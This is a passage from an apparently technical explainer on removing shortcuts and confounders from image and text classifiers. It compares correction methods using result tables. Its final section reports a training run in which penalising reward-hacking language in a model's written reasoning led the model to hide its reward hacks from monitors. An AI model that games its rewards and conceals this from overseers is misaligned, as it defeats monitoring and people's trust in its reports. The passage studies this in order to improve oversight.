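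The table gives the accuracy (%) of one type of network on test images that all contain the confounder. The hidden message is a barely visible change to the lowest bits of the pixel values.

| Correction | Brightness, X-rays | Hidden message, skin | Timestamp, ImageNet | Collar, hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| Input mask | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| Concept projected out | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
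| Concept added | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| Sensitivity penalised | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

The penalty did best or tied for best on every dataset, including with the two other types of network tested. It lowered accuracy on images without the confounder by at most 5.5 percentage points. The mask helped slightly more against the hidden message than against the timestamp, which does not fit neatly with the argument about location, since the timestamp has a clear location. The collar is a confounder because the men with dark hair in the data often wear suits. Projecting out the collar reduced accuracy even on photographs without one, from 93.7% to 56.6%.

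### Collateral damage

Bareeva and colleagues measured this damage for plasters, skin markings and reflections, three confounders in a public collection of skin photographs. Projecting all three out of a network lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 83.3% to 61.0%. For synthetic pictures of ten kinds of bird, projecting ten background objects out of the network lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, well below chance.

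Their remedy, reactive ClArC, corrects the network's activations only for images that meet a condition. The network makes a prediction, a check determines which confounders to remove, if any, and the later layers run again on the corrected activation. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the confounder, that a detector has found the confounder in the image, or both. An expert who has looked at the heatmap can also trigger the correction. For example, if a network uses hurdles as a shortcut for recognising horses, removing hurdles may also remove stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Correcting only images classified as horses does not affect images classified as zebras.

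The table shows accuracy (%) for two networks on the skin photographs. For the last two columns, the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test image.

| Correction | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, VGG-16 | Reflections, ResNet-18 | Reflections, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 79.5 | 50.1 | 20.1 |
| Projection on every image | 61.0 | 63.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Only for associated classes | 83.3 | 78.2 | 59.5 | 47.7 |
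| Only when detected | 83.0 | 79.2 | 46.2 | 27.6 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 | 79.2 | 50.3 | 27.4 |

All the reactive versions restored accuracy on clean images, but a correction that never ran would do that too, so the images with reflections are the harder test. On those images, the versions with a detector barely helped VGG-16, probably because the detector missed many reflections. Projecting the concept out of every image helped much more, so it may be the right choice where almost every image has the confounder.

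Correcting by predicted class worked well on the skin photographs, but it can fail if the confounder's vector overlaps with features of the class itself. In another experiment with synthetic birds, a green box always appeared with one of two classes, and clean birds of that class also scored high on the box's vector. Correcting only the images classified as that class lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same drop as correcting every image. With a detector, clean accuracy was 97.6%. Reactive correction limits how many images are damaged, but the corrected images can still lose valid evidence.

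Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to fix the vector instead. On photographs of celebrities, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because the two often occur together. The method computes vectors for many labelled concepts at once and penalises any overlap:

$$L = L_{\text{vector}} + \alpha\,\big\|CC^\top - I\big\|^2$$

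The first term keeps each vector close to its covariance solution. The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosine similarities between them. The second term is zero when every pair of vectors is perpendicular. In the horse example, we would also compute a vector for the shape, and the second term would turn the tag's vector from (0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1).

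To test the effect on collateral damage, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The difference of averages for the timestamp therefore includes about 0.4 times the effect of the box. Projecting out this vector improved accuracy slightly on photographs with a timestamp but lowered it markedly on clean ones. The network corrected with the perpendicular vector did well on both.

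The method can separate a confounder only from concepts that someone has labelled, so separating it from pale skin, for instance, would require labels for pale skin. If $\alpha$ is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues guard against this by checking how well each vector still separates images with and without its concept. Pahde and colleagues found that the vectors with the best separation were less accurate, so a better check would be to paste the confounder into images and measure how the activations change.

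### Pruning neurons

A simpler way to remove a concept is to switch off the neurons that respond to it. Dreyer and colleagues did this with a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They found the neurons with SemanticLens, which labels them with the help of CLIP, in this case a version trained on skin images. They looked for the signs that dermatologists use, such as ragged borders, and for known confounders. The neurons they found included one each for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bars of rulers. The network used redness and plasters as strong evidence against melanoma.

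They pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer without retraining. Alternatively, they removed the training images with these confounders and retrained the network while pasting artificial confounders onto random images. Both corrections raised accuracy on clean test images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

Pruning achieved little. Adding a red tint to the test images still lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that redness also affected neurons with other main functions, which the researchers had kept. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the confounders.

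### Removing features from a language model

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to remove units smaller than neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses them in a method called SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Class artifact compensation could not be used here, because it needs at least one class in which some examples have the confounder and others do not.

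SHIFT works in four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features that contribute to the classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the first step found 67 features. To interpret each feature, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They needed no extra labelled biographies. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

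They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy measures how often the output matches the person's gender rather than their profession, so 50% would mean the classifier favours neither gender for either job.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
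| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Gender accuracy did not rise after retraining, even though gender still predicted profession in the biographies used and the classifier could have relearned the shortcut through other features. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing the 55 with the largest effect on gender accuracy, a method that requires labels separating gender from profession.

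The neuron results are consistent with those from the skin-lesion network. Marks and colleagues had also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, removing 55 left much of the shortcut in place.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the confounder in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this fully, because they had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. The method also needs good autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and a person can't inspect anything the autoencoders fail to capture.

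SHIFT removes a shortcut after the classifier has learned it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, proposed by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, instead removes unwanted concepts from a language model's activations during fine-tuning. The aim is for the model to learn the new task without relying on those concepts.

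## How well the correction methods perform when compared

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own new methods, each on different data. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same flawed networks. They deliberately kept the data scarce and the confounder strong, as in a small medical study. The corrections based on explanations mostly beat two standard methods that don't use them, but the scores make the ranking look more certain than it is.

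### Five corrections on the same networks

The study uses five image datasets, each with two classes and one known confounder:

| Dataset | Question | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
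| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets have two variants each. In the symmetric variant, 98% of each class falls into its majority group, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric variant, the confounder is split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, which leaves one minority group. Each variant has 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between models, so a minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images that the researchers used unmodified, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

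Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each of the nine variants and corrected each model in five ways. Two of the corrections don't use explanations. Group-robust training (Group DRO) gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on an equal number of images from each group. The other three are projecting out a concept vector, penalising sensitivity to it, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds the counterfactuals that a teacher rejects to the training data. All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation had access to the true group labels.

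Each cell below gives the average group accuracy, then the worst group accuracy, in per cent on test images.

| Variant | Uncorrected | Last-layer reweighting | Group-robust training | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
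| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
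| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine variants and the second highest in two more. On symmetric Squares, it raised accuracy from chance level to 94.5%. It was the only method that helped much on Blond, where the confounder is spread over many features such as beards, hairstyles and make-up. Its mean over all nine variants was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for the sensitivity penalty, 75.2% for projection, 71.3% for group-robust training, 68.8% for reweighting and 64.7% without correction.

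Its lead is much smaller in worst group accuracy, where it averages 63.4% and the sensitivity penalty averages 60.5%, because of its results on the tissue images. On symmetric Camelyon17, its worst group accuracy was 45.9%, behind three other methods. On the asymmetric variant, it left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group-robust training raised worst group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender saw nothing obviously wrong in the counterfactuals for that variant, but without a pathologist's training they couldn't tell whether an altered image still showed cancer. They had no clear idea how to fix the problem.

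The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. After a projection, fine-tuning usually took one or two minutes. Group-robust training needed hundreds of passes through the data and up to two hours. The sensitivity penalty sometimes needed more than 200 passes, and its best settings varied so much between datasets that each one required a long search. Counterfactual knowledge distillation needed too much computation for an extensive search, so the researchers mostly used its default settings. This makes its scores more impressive, since the settings for the sensitivity penalty and projection were tuned.

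### Why the ranking is uncertain

Bender created counterfactual knowledge distillation, and both researchers had co-written a 2025 paper on it. The method's scores on Follicles and the four symmetric variants are identical in the two papers, so the later study is not an independent replication. The scores for last-layer reweighting changed, though. Its average group accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 was 71.9% in the paper by Bender and colleagues and 63.2% in the later one. On Follicles it rose from 73.3% to 82.7%, partly because the uncorrected network was also better in the later paper. Counterfactual knowledge distillation's lead over reweighting on Follicles therefore fell from 10.6 points to 1.2. Follicles has about 150 test images, and its smallest group has about a dozen, so one image can change the average by 2 points.

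Reweighting was also at a disadvantage. On every dataset except Follicles, it had only 32 images to learn from, 8 per group, all from the original training set. The uncorrected networks had usually memorised these images, so the loss was close to zero before reweighting began and the final layer hardly changed. The method's inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work from the same data. Reweighting came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the uncorrected network still got 18% of them wrong.

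Delzer and Bender also suggest that retraining only the last layer may not be enough when the features are as simple as brightness. Their own results make this unlikely for Squares. Counterfactual knowledge distillation also retrained only the last layer there, but it reached 94.5% while reweighting reached 52.1%, probably because it used new images.

The teacher in these experiments was an oracle trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone with such data could use the oracle as their classifier and wouldn't need to correct another model. The study doesn't test how well a real expert would do as the teacher. However, the competing methods received correct group labels, which practitioners often lack as well.

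Choosing between models was a bigger problem. The researchers picked the settings for most methods by average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two images, one image moves that average by 12.5 points. If a setting leaves the network guessing on minority images in a symmetric variant, the network would still get all four right one time in sixteen, so a search over a hundred such settings would produce about six that look perfect by luck. This matters more for methods with more settings, so it hurts projection and the sensitivity penalty most. Even on Follicles, where the minority groups have more than two validation images each, the search over projection's settings chose a concept vector that gave 76.6% on the test images. The covariance vector would have given 81.1% with the other settings unchanged.

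Four of the five methods also need group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. They got no usable labels for four of the nine variants: both versions of Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 and asymmetric Smiling. (Their text names symmetric Smiling instead, but their tables include results for that variant and none for the asymmetric one.) Even for the other five variants, automatic clustering almost never worked, and they had to outline the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map. They also knew which confounder they were looking for. On symmetric Smiling, the clusters marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. SpRAy sometimes grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and Blond images by background colour. The bar and the background may be real shortcuts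 that an auditor would want to know about, but finding them doesn't help to correct for the hospital or for gender.

With SpRAy's labels, projection still improved the average on all five variants. The sensitivity penalty's results changed inconsistently when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones. They fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no correction. On symmetric Squares they rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Bad labels in the validation set caused much of the drop on Smiling. Among the twenty candidates with the best validation scores, the one ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the network chosen with true labels.

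The results above all come from small networks trained from scratch, but many practitioners now start from a foundation model. Bender and colleagues tested correction in this setting on symmetric Camelyon17, training only a linear classifier on top of UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. Average group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with reweighting and 75.2% with counterfactual knowledge distillation. The 1.6-point gain over reweighting may not justify training an image generator and collecting thousands of judgements.

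### An earlier comparison of corrections with masks

Delzer and Bender did not test methods that use expert masks, but Friedrich and colleagues compared six of them in 2022. The 2022 comparison used pictures of digits and clothing with a misleading grey square, and about 21,000 skin photographs with coloured patches. Four of the methods penalise attributions inside the mask but compute them differently. One uses Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and another uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model. The other two methods are HINT, which rewards attributions on the right evidence, and counterexamples.

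The table first gives test accuracy (%) with correct masks. It then shows how accuracy on the clothing pictures changed with poor masks, compared with no correction. "Half masks" covered only half of the square, and "arbitrary masks" marked an unrelated part of the picture.

| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Training time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
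| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | | | 96 s |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | +12.4 | +7.9 | 291 s |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 | 1,009 s |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | +16.8 | +12.2 | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | +21.0 | −3.2 | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | +3.4 | −1.2 | 178 s |

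The input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, the oldest of the four penalties, performed best overall. It restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without the squares (98.8% and 89.1%), and needed only a few dozen masks among 60,000 training images. It also worked well with masks that covered only half of the square. Counterexamples did not, because the other half remained in every corrected copy. With arbitrary masks, the accuracy of the influence-function penalty fell to about 21%.

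Practitioners often discover a shortcut only after training, so Friedrich and colleagues also tested turning on each correction after 50 passes of ordinary training. The model recovered with four of the six methods, but not with the influence-function or contextual decomposition penalties.

These scores are somewhat optimistic because Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight of each penalty that gave the highest accuracy on test images without the shortcut. The best weights ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000. The skin photographs are closer to a real problem, and no method improved accuracy on them. With the input-gradient penalty, the network was 94.2% accurate on the test set whose benign images had patches and 88.1% accurate on the one whose benign images had none. Without correction, the figures were 93.0% and 88.4%, so the penalty did not narrow the gap. The researchers suspected that the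 collection contained other confounders, such as the dark corners of some images.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what a practitioner has to work with.

| Available | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many images without the confounder | Discard the affected images and retrain | Other confounders remain |
| Masks of the confounder | Input-gradient penalty | Fails if the confounder has no clear location |
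| Masks of the object | Paste the objects onto other backgrounds | Loses accuracy where the background is useful evidence |
| Group labels and about 90 or more images per group | Last-layer reweighting | Little effect on images the network has memorised |
| Group labels but few minority images | Sensitivity penalty, or projection if there is little time for tuning | Choosing a bad setting by luck |
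| A good image generator and an expert | Counterfactual knowledge distillation | The expert can't judge the generated images |
| No permission to retrain | Projection, or switching off features | Damage to legitimate evidence |

A few dozen extra validation images from the minority groups would probably help more than a better algorithm, whichever row applies. If a model is 80% accurate on a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two validation images and 6 with fifty.

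With masks, there is now a good case for adding a second term to the gradient penalty. The penalty only makes the network insensitive to the masked region at the training images themselves, and the network can still respond to larger changes there. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, instead train the network to give the right answer when the masked region changes:

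$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss, $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, and $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ per pixel. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so multiplying $\epsilon$ by $m$ limits the change to the masked region. In practice, training has to approximate the worst change, which gets harder as the mask grows.

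Heo and colleagues use a linear model trained on random perturbations to show the difficulty. The model has $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the answer and one relevant feature that equals the answer plus noise of variance $1/K$. The irrelevant features get $D/(D+K)$ of the total weight. With $K = 10$, their share is half for 10 irrelevant features and 99% for 1,000. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend combining the perturbations with the gradient penalty, and report that the combination made 20% to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

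In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) merge the two ideas by penalising the largest gradient they can find near each training image. They report about 20% fewer errors than earlier methods, including the combination, and find that masks on 20% of the training images could be enough. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number, so an expert with limited time should draw a few carefully.

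If no expert can draw masks, a program might be able to generate them. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), training with masks from a general segmentation tool worked better than training without an explanation loss, and masks from a network trained along with the classifier worked better still. But these masks contain no expert knowledge. A mask network that learns from the same biased images could mark the copyright tag as relevant, so someone should check a sample of its masks before using them.

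If group labels are missing but the confounder is known, labelling by hand may be the quickest solution. Labelling a thousand images takes a thousand yes-or-no answers, a quarter of the number of judgements that counterfactual knowledge distillation required in Delzer and Bender's study. If the confounder is unknown, clustering is still the first method to try. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a newer method that groups images by where the shortcut evidence lies and ranks the groups by risk. Reviewing the high-risk groups uncovered more of a model's errors than reviewing random images. The method is therefore useful for an audit, but this result doesn't show that its groups are accurate enough to serve as labels for a correction.

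Using an expert and an image generator is most valuable when a minority group has no examples, since none of the other four methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison can correct a model when two symmetric groups are empty. Before paying for thousands of judgements, it makes sense to show the expert a few dozen counterfactuals. If the expert can't tell which class they belong to, the method is likely to fail, as it may have on the tissue images.

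The projection scores in the large table are a poor guide when retraining isn't allowed, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the later layers after projecting. If a network treats a bold watermark as evidence of a smile and a faint one as evidence against it, making every watermark faint would push every face towards "not smiling", and only fine-tuning could undo that. A copyright tag that appears only on some of the horses is a better candidate for projection alone, because the network has already learned to classify horses without one.

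## Checking that the model changed, not only its explanation

A training penalty on attributions can fall because the model has stopped using the wrong evidence, or because its attributions have changed while it still uses that evidence. The loss is equally low in both cases, and heatmaps drawn with the attribution method used in training look equally good.

A very simple classifier can show the second outcome. Let $t$ be 1 if a picture has a copyright tag and −1 if it doesn't, and let the score for "horse" be

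$$f(t) = \min\big(1, \max(-1,\, 2t)\big).$$

The score rises from −1 to 1 as $t$ goes from −½ to ½ and is flat everywhere else. Every training picture has $t = 1$ or $t = -1$, where the gradient is zero, so the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues is also zero. But the classifier uses only the tag, and erasing it moves the score from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients, with an untagged picture as the baseline, would give the tag an attribution of 2, the whole change in the score. Editing the input or using another attribution method would therefore reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag, but the training loss would not.

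### Better accuracy without better heatmaps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that a network which generalises well will also have attributions in the right places. They used two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from the same side, either front or back. The test sets reversed both patterns, so a network that relied on the confounder could score an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

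The mask for the first task was a circle that left out the edges of the picture, where the two collections visibly differed. For pneumonia, it was a set of boxes around the affected areas. Viviano and colleagues used the masks in five ways:

- The control simply trained on images in which the pixels outside the mask had been shuffled. It had no explanation loss.
- The activation-difference loss penalised the distance between the network's activations for the original image and for the shuffled one.
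- The adversarial loss trained a second network to tell those two sets of activations apart, and trained the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask penalised the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
- The last method was the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

To measure how well attributions matched a mask, they selected as many pixels as the mask contained, taking those with the highest attributions. The overlap is the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with overlap computed from integrated gradients.

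| Training | AUROC, hospital confounded | Overlap | AUROC, view confounded | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

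On the pneumonia task, the activation-difference loss raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the highest overlap when measured with input gradients (0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training), but its AUROC was no better than guessing. On both tasks, a developer who chose the network with the best heatmaps would have rejected the one that generalised best.

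The fall in overlap is less striking than it sounds because the overlap was already low. If the boxes cover a tenth of an image, randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.05. Even the ordinary network trained without confounding, which reached an AUROC of 0.76, had an overlap of only 0.10. So these heatmaps were poor at locating pneumonia whether or not the network relied on the view. The activation-difference loss doesn't act on attributions, so its result shows that heatmap overlap and generalisation can change independently, not that a network satisfied an explanation loss without changing how it makes predictions.

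The control generalised better than ordinary training on both tasks, although its results varied a lot between runs. Yet its average heatmaps put even more weight on the shoulders, which were never intact in its training images. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar patterns outside it. If so, the heatmap may correctly show that the shoulders affect the network's output, but mislead readers into thinking that the network relies on a shortcut. It would be a shortcut only if the network used the shoulders to identify which hospital the picture came from.

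Ross and colleagues' penalty lowered AUROC from 0.70 to 0.57 on the heart task and had no effect on the pneumonia task. Tuning may partly explain this, because Viviano and colleagues searched for penalty weights between 0.0001 and 10, using a single seed, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used a weight of 1,000. However, all the methods had an advantage that practitioners rarely have, since the validation images reversed the confounder just as the test images did.

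Attributions and accuracy did improve together on a synthetic task in which networks counted crosses and a small box in a corner revealed the answer. The area inside the masks contained no sign of this confounder. In an X-ray, however, the view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, and none of these methods can remove a confounder that lies inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues name this as one likely reason for their results. They also caution that their samples were small, their training and test data differed greatly, and they tested only medical images, so they don't rule out a closer relationship between attributions and accuracy elsewhere.

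### Agreement under one measure only

A study of text classifiers gives more direct evidence that training can change an explanation and little else. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used an explanation loss that penalised differences between the attributions and a human rationale, the words that justify the label. They then checked the classifiers with attribution methods that the loss had not used.

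Their classifiers are transformers, which process a text in layers. In each layer, every word's vector takes in information from the other words, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. One of their attribution methods uses only the top layer's attention weights. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers, and input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. They kept several other methods out of training, including DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the whole network.

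The agreement scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a word from the rationale has a higher attribution than a word outside it, so 50 means no relationship. The F1 scores come from a separate set of long film reviews. "Added" means training minimised the usual weighted sum of task loss and explanation loss. "Forced" means training minimised the task loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the network could reach. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

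| Explanation loss | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention, added | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, added | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 92.7 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
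| Input × gradient, added | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Input × gradient, forced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 |

The attention loss raised agreement under top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement under DecompX barely changed, even when Ferreira and colleagues forced the loss lower. They also measured attention layer by layer and found that agreement had improved only in the top layer. However, ALTI, another whole-model method, showed a modest rise, from 59.0 to 64.5.

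A model can easily satisfy a loss on top-layer attention without changing which words it relies on, because by the top layer a word's vector also contains information from other words. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews which mention a certain director are positive, and the rationale for one review is the word "superb". In a lower layer, the vector at "superb" could take 90% of its content from the director's name and 10% from "superb". If the top layer then put all its attention on "superb", the explanation loss would be zero, although 90% of the information came from the name. Rollout multiplies the weights along the path, so it would give the name 0.9 and "superb" 0.1. To satisfy a loss based on rollout, the network has to change its lower layers as well.

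This makes whole-model losses harder to reduce. When Ferreira and colleagues added one to the task loss, agreement barely rose, even when measured with the explanation method used in training. They had chosen the settings by classification performance, which favoured networks that did little to reduce the explanation loss. Giving the explanation loss more weight reduced that loss but increased the task loss, so relying on the rationale did not help the network to classify.

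Forcing agreement under input × gradient cut F1 on the long reviews from 91.0 to 75.8. This was the largest drop in the study but not the most representative, because the 15 runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, so some of them must have gone badly wrong. Agreement under DecompX also rose by less than 3 points, which suggests that a whole-model loss, too, can improve the explanation without changing the model as much. Forcing agreement under rollout raised agreement under DecompX much more, to 76.9, and lowered F1 by only 1.4 points on the long reviews and 3.3 on test sentences like those used in training. The networks that relied most on the rationale were therefore only somewhat worse classifiers. The study covers one task and one pretrained network. Some of the drop in F1 may also come from rationales that left out useful words, since a heuristic selected the rationale words from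 human annotations.

### A penalty on written reasoning

The reasoning that some language models write out before they answer is another kind of explanation, and training can distort it in a similar way. Dragan and Popa report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the tests for some code.

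*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

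The fall in vocabulary overstates how much reward hacking the model stopped mentioning. If the number of reward hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would still have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported the same tendency, finding that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

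In both settings, training targets a description of how the model works, and that description can improve without the behaviour improving. Google could detect this because it examined the solutions separately from the reasoning. But written reasoning is easier to distort than an attribution. The model produces the reasoning word by word, so training can change the words directly, and they need not match the computation behind the answer. An attribution is a fixed calculation on the model. A penalty can lower the tag's gradient only by changing how the score varies near the training images, and attributions from integrated gradients must add up to the difference in score between the baseline and the image. Google's figures are therefore not evidence of how often an explanation loss fails on an image classifier.

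In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the monitors remain useful. Someone who trains with an explanation loss can likewise keep at least one attribution method out of training and use it only for checking.

### Gains without a known cause

Explanation losses can still be worth using when nobody knows why they work. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, adding the attention loss raised average F1 on all four collections of reviews from outside the training source:

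| Reviews | Ordinary training | Attention loss added | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
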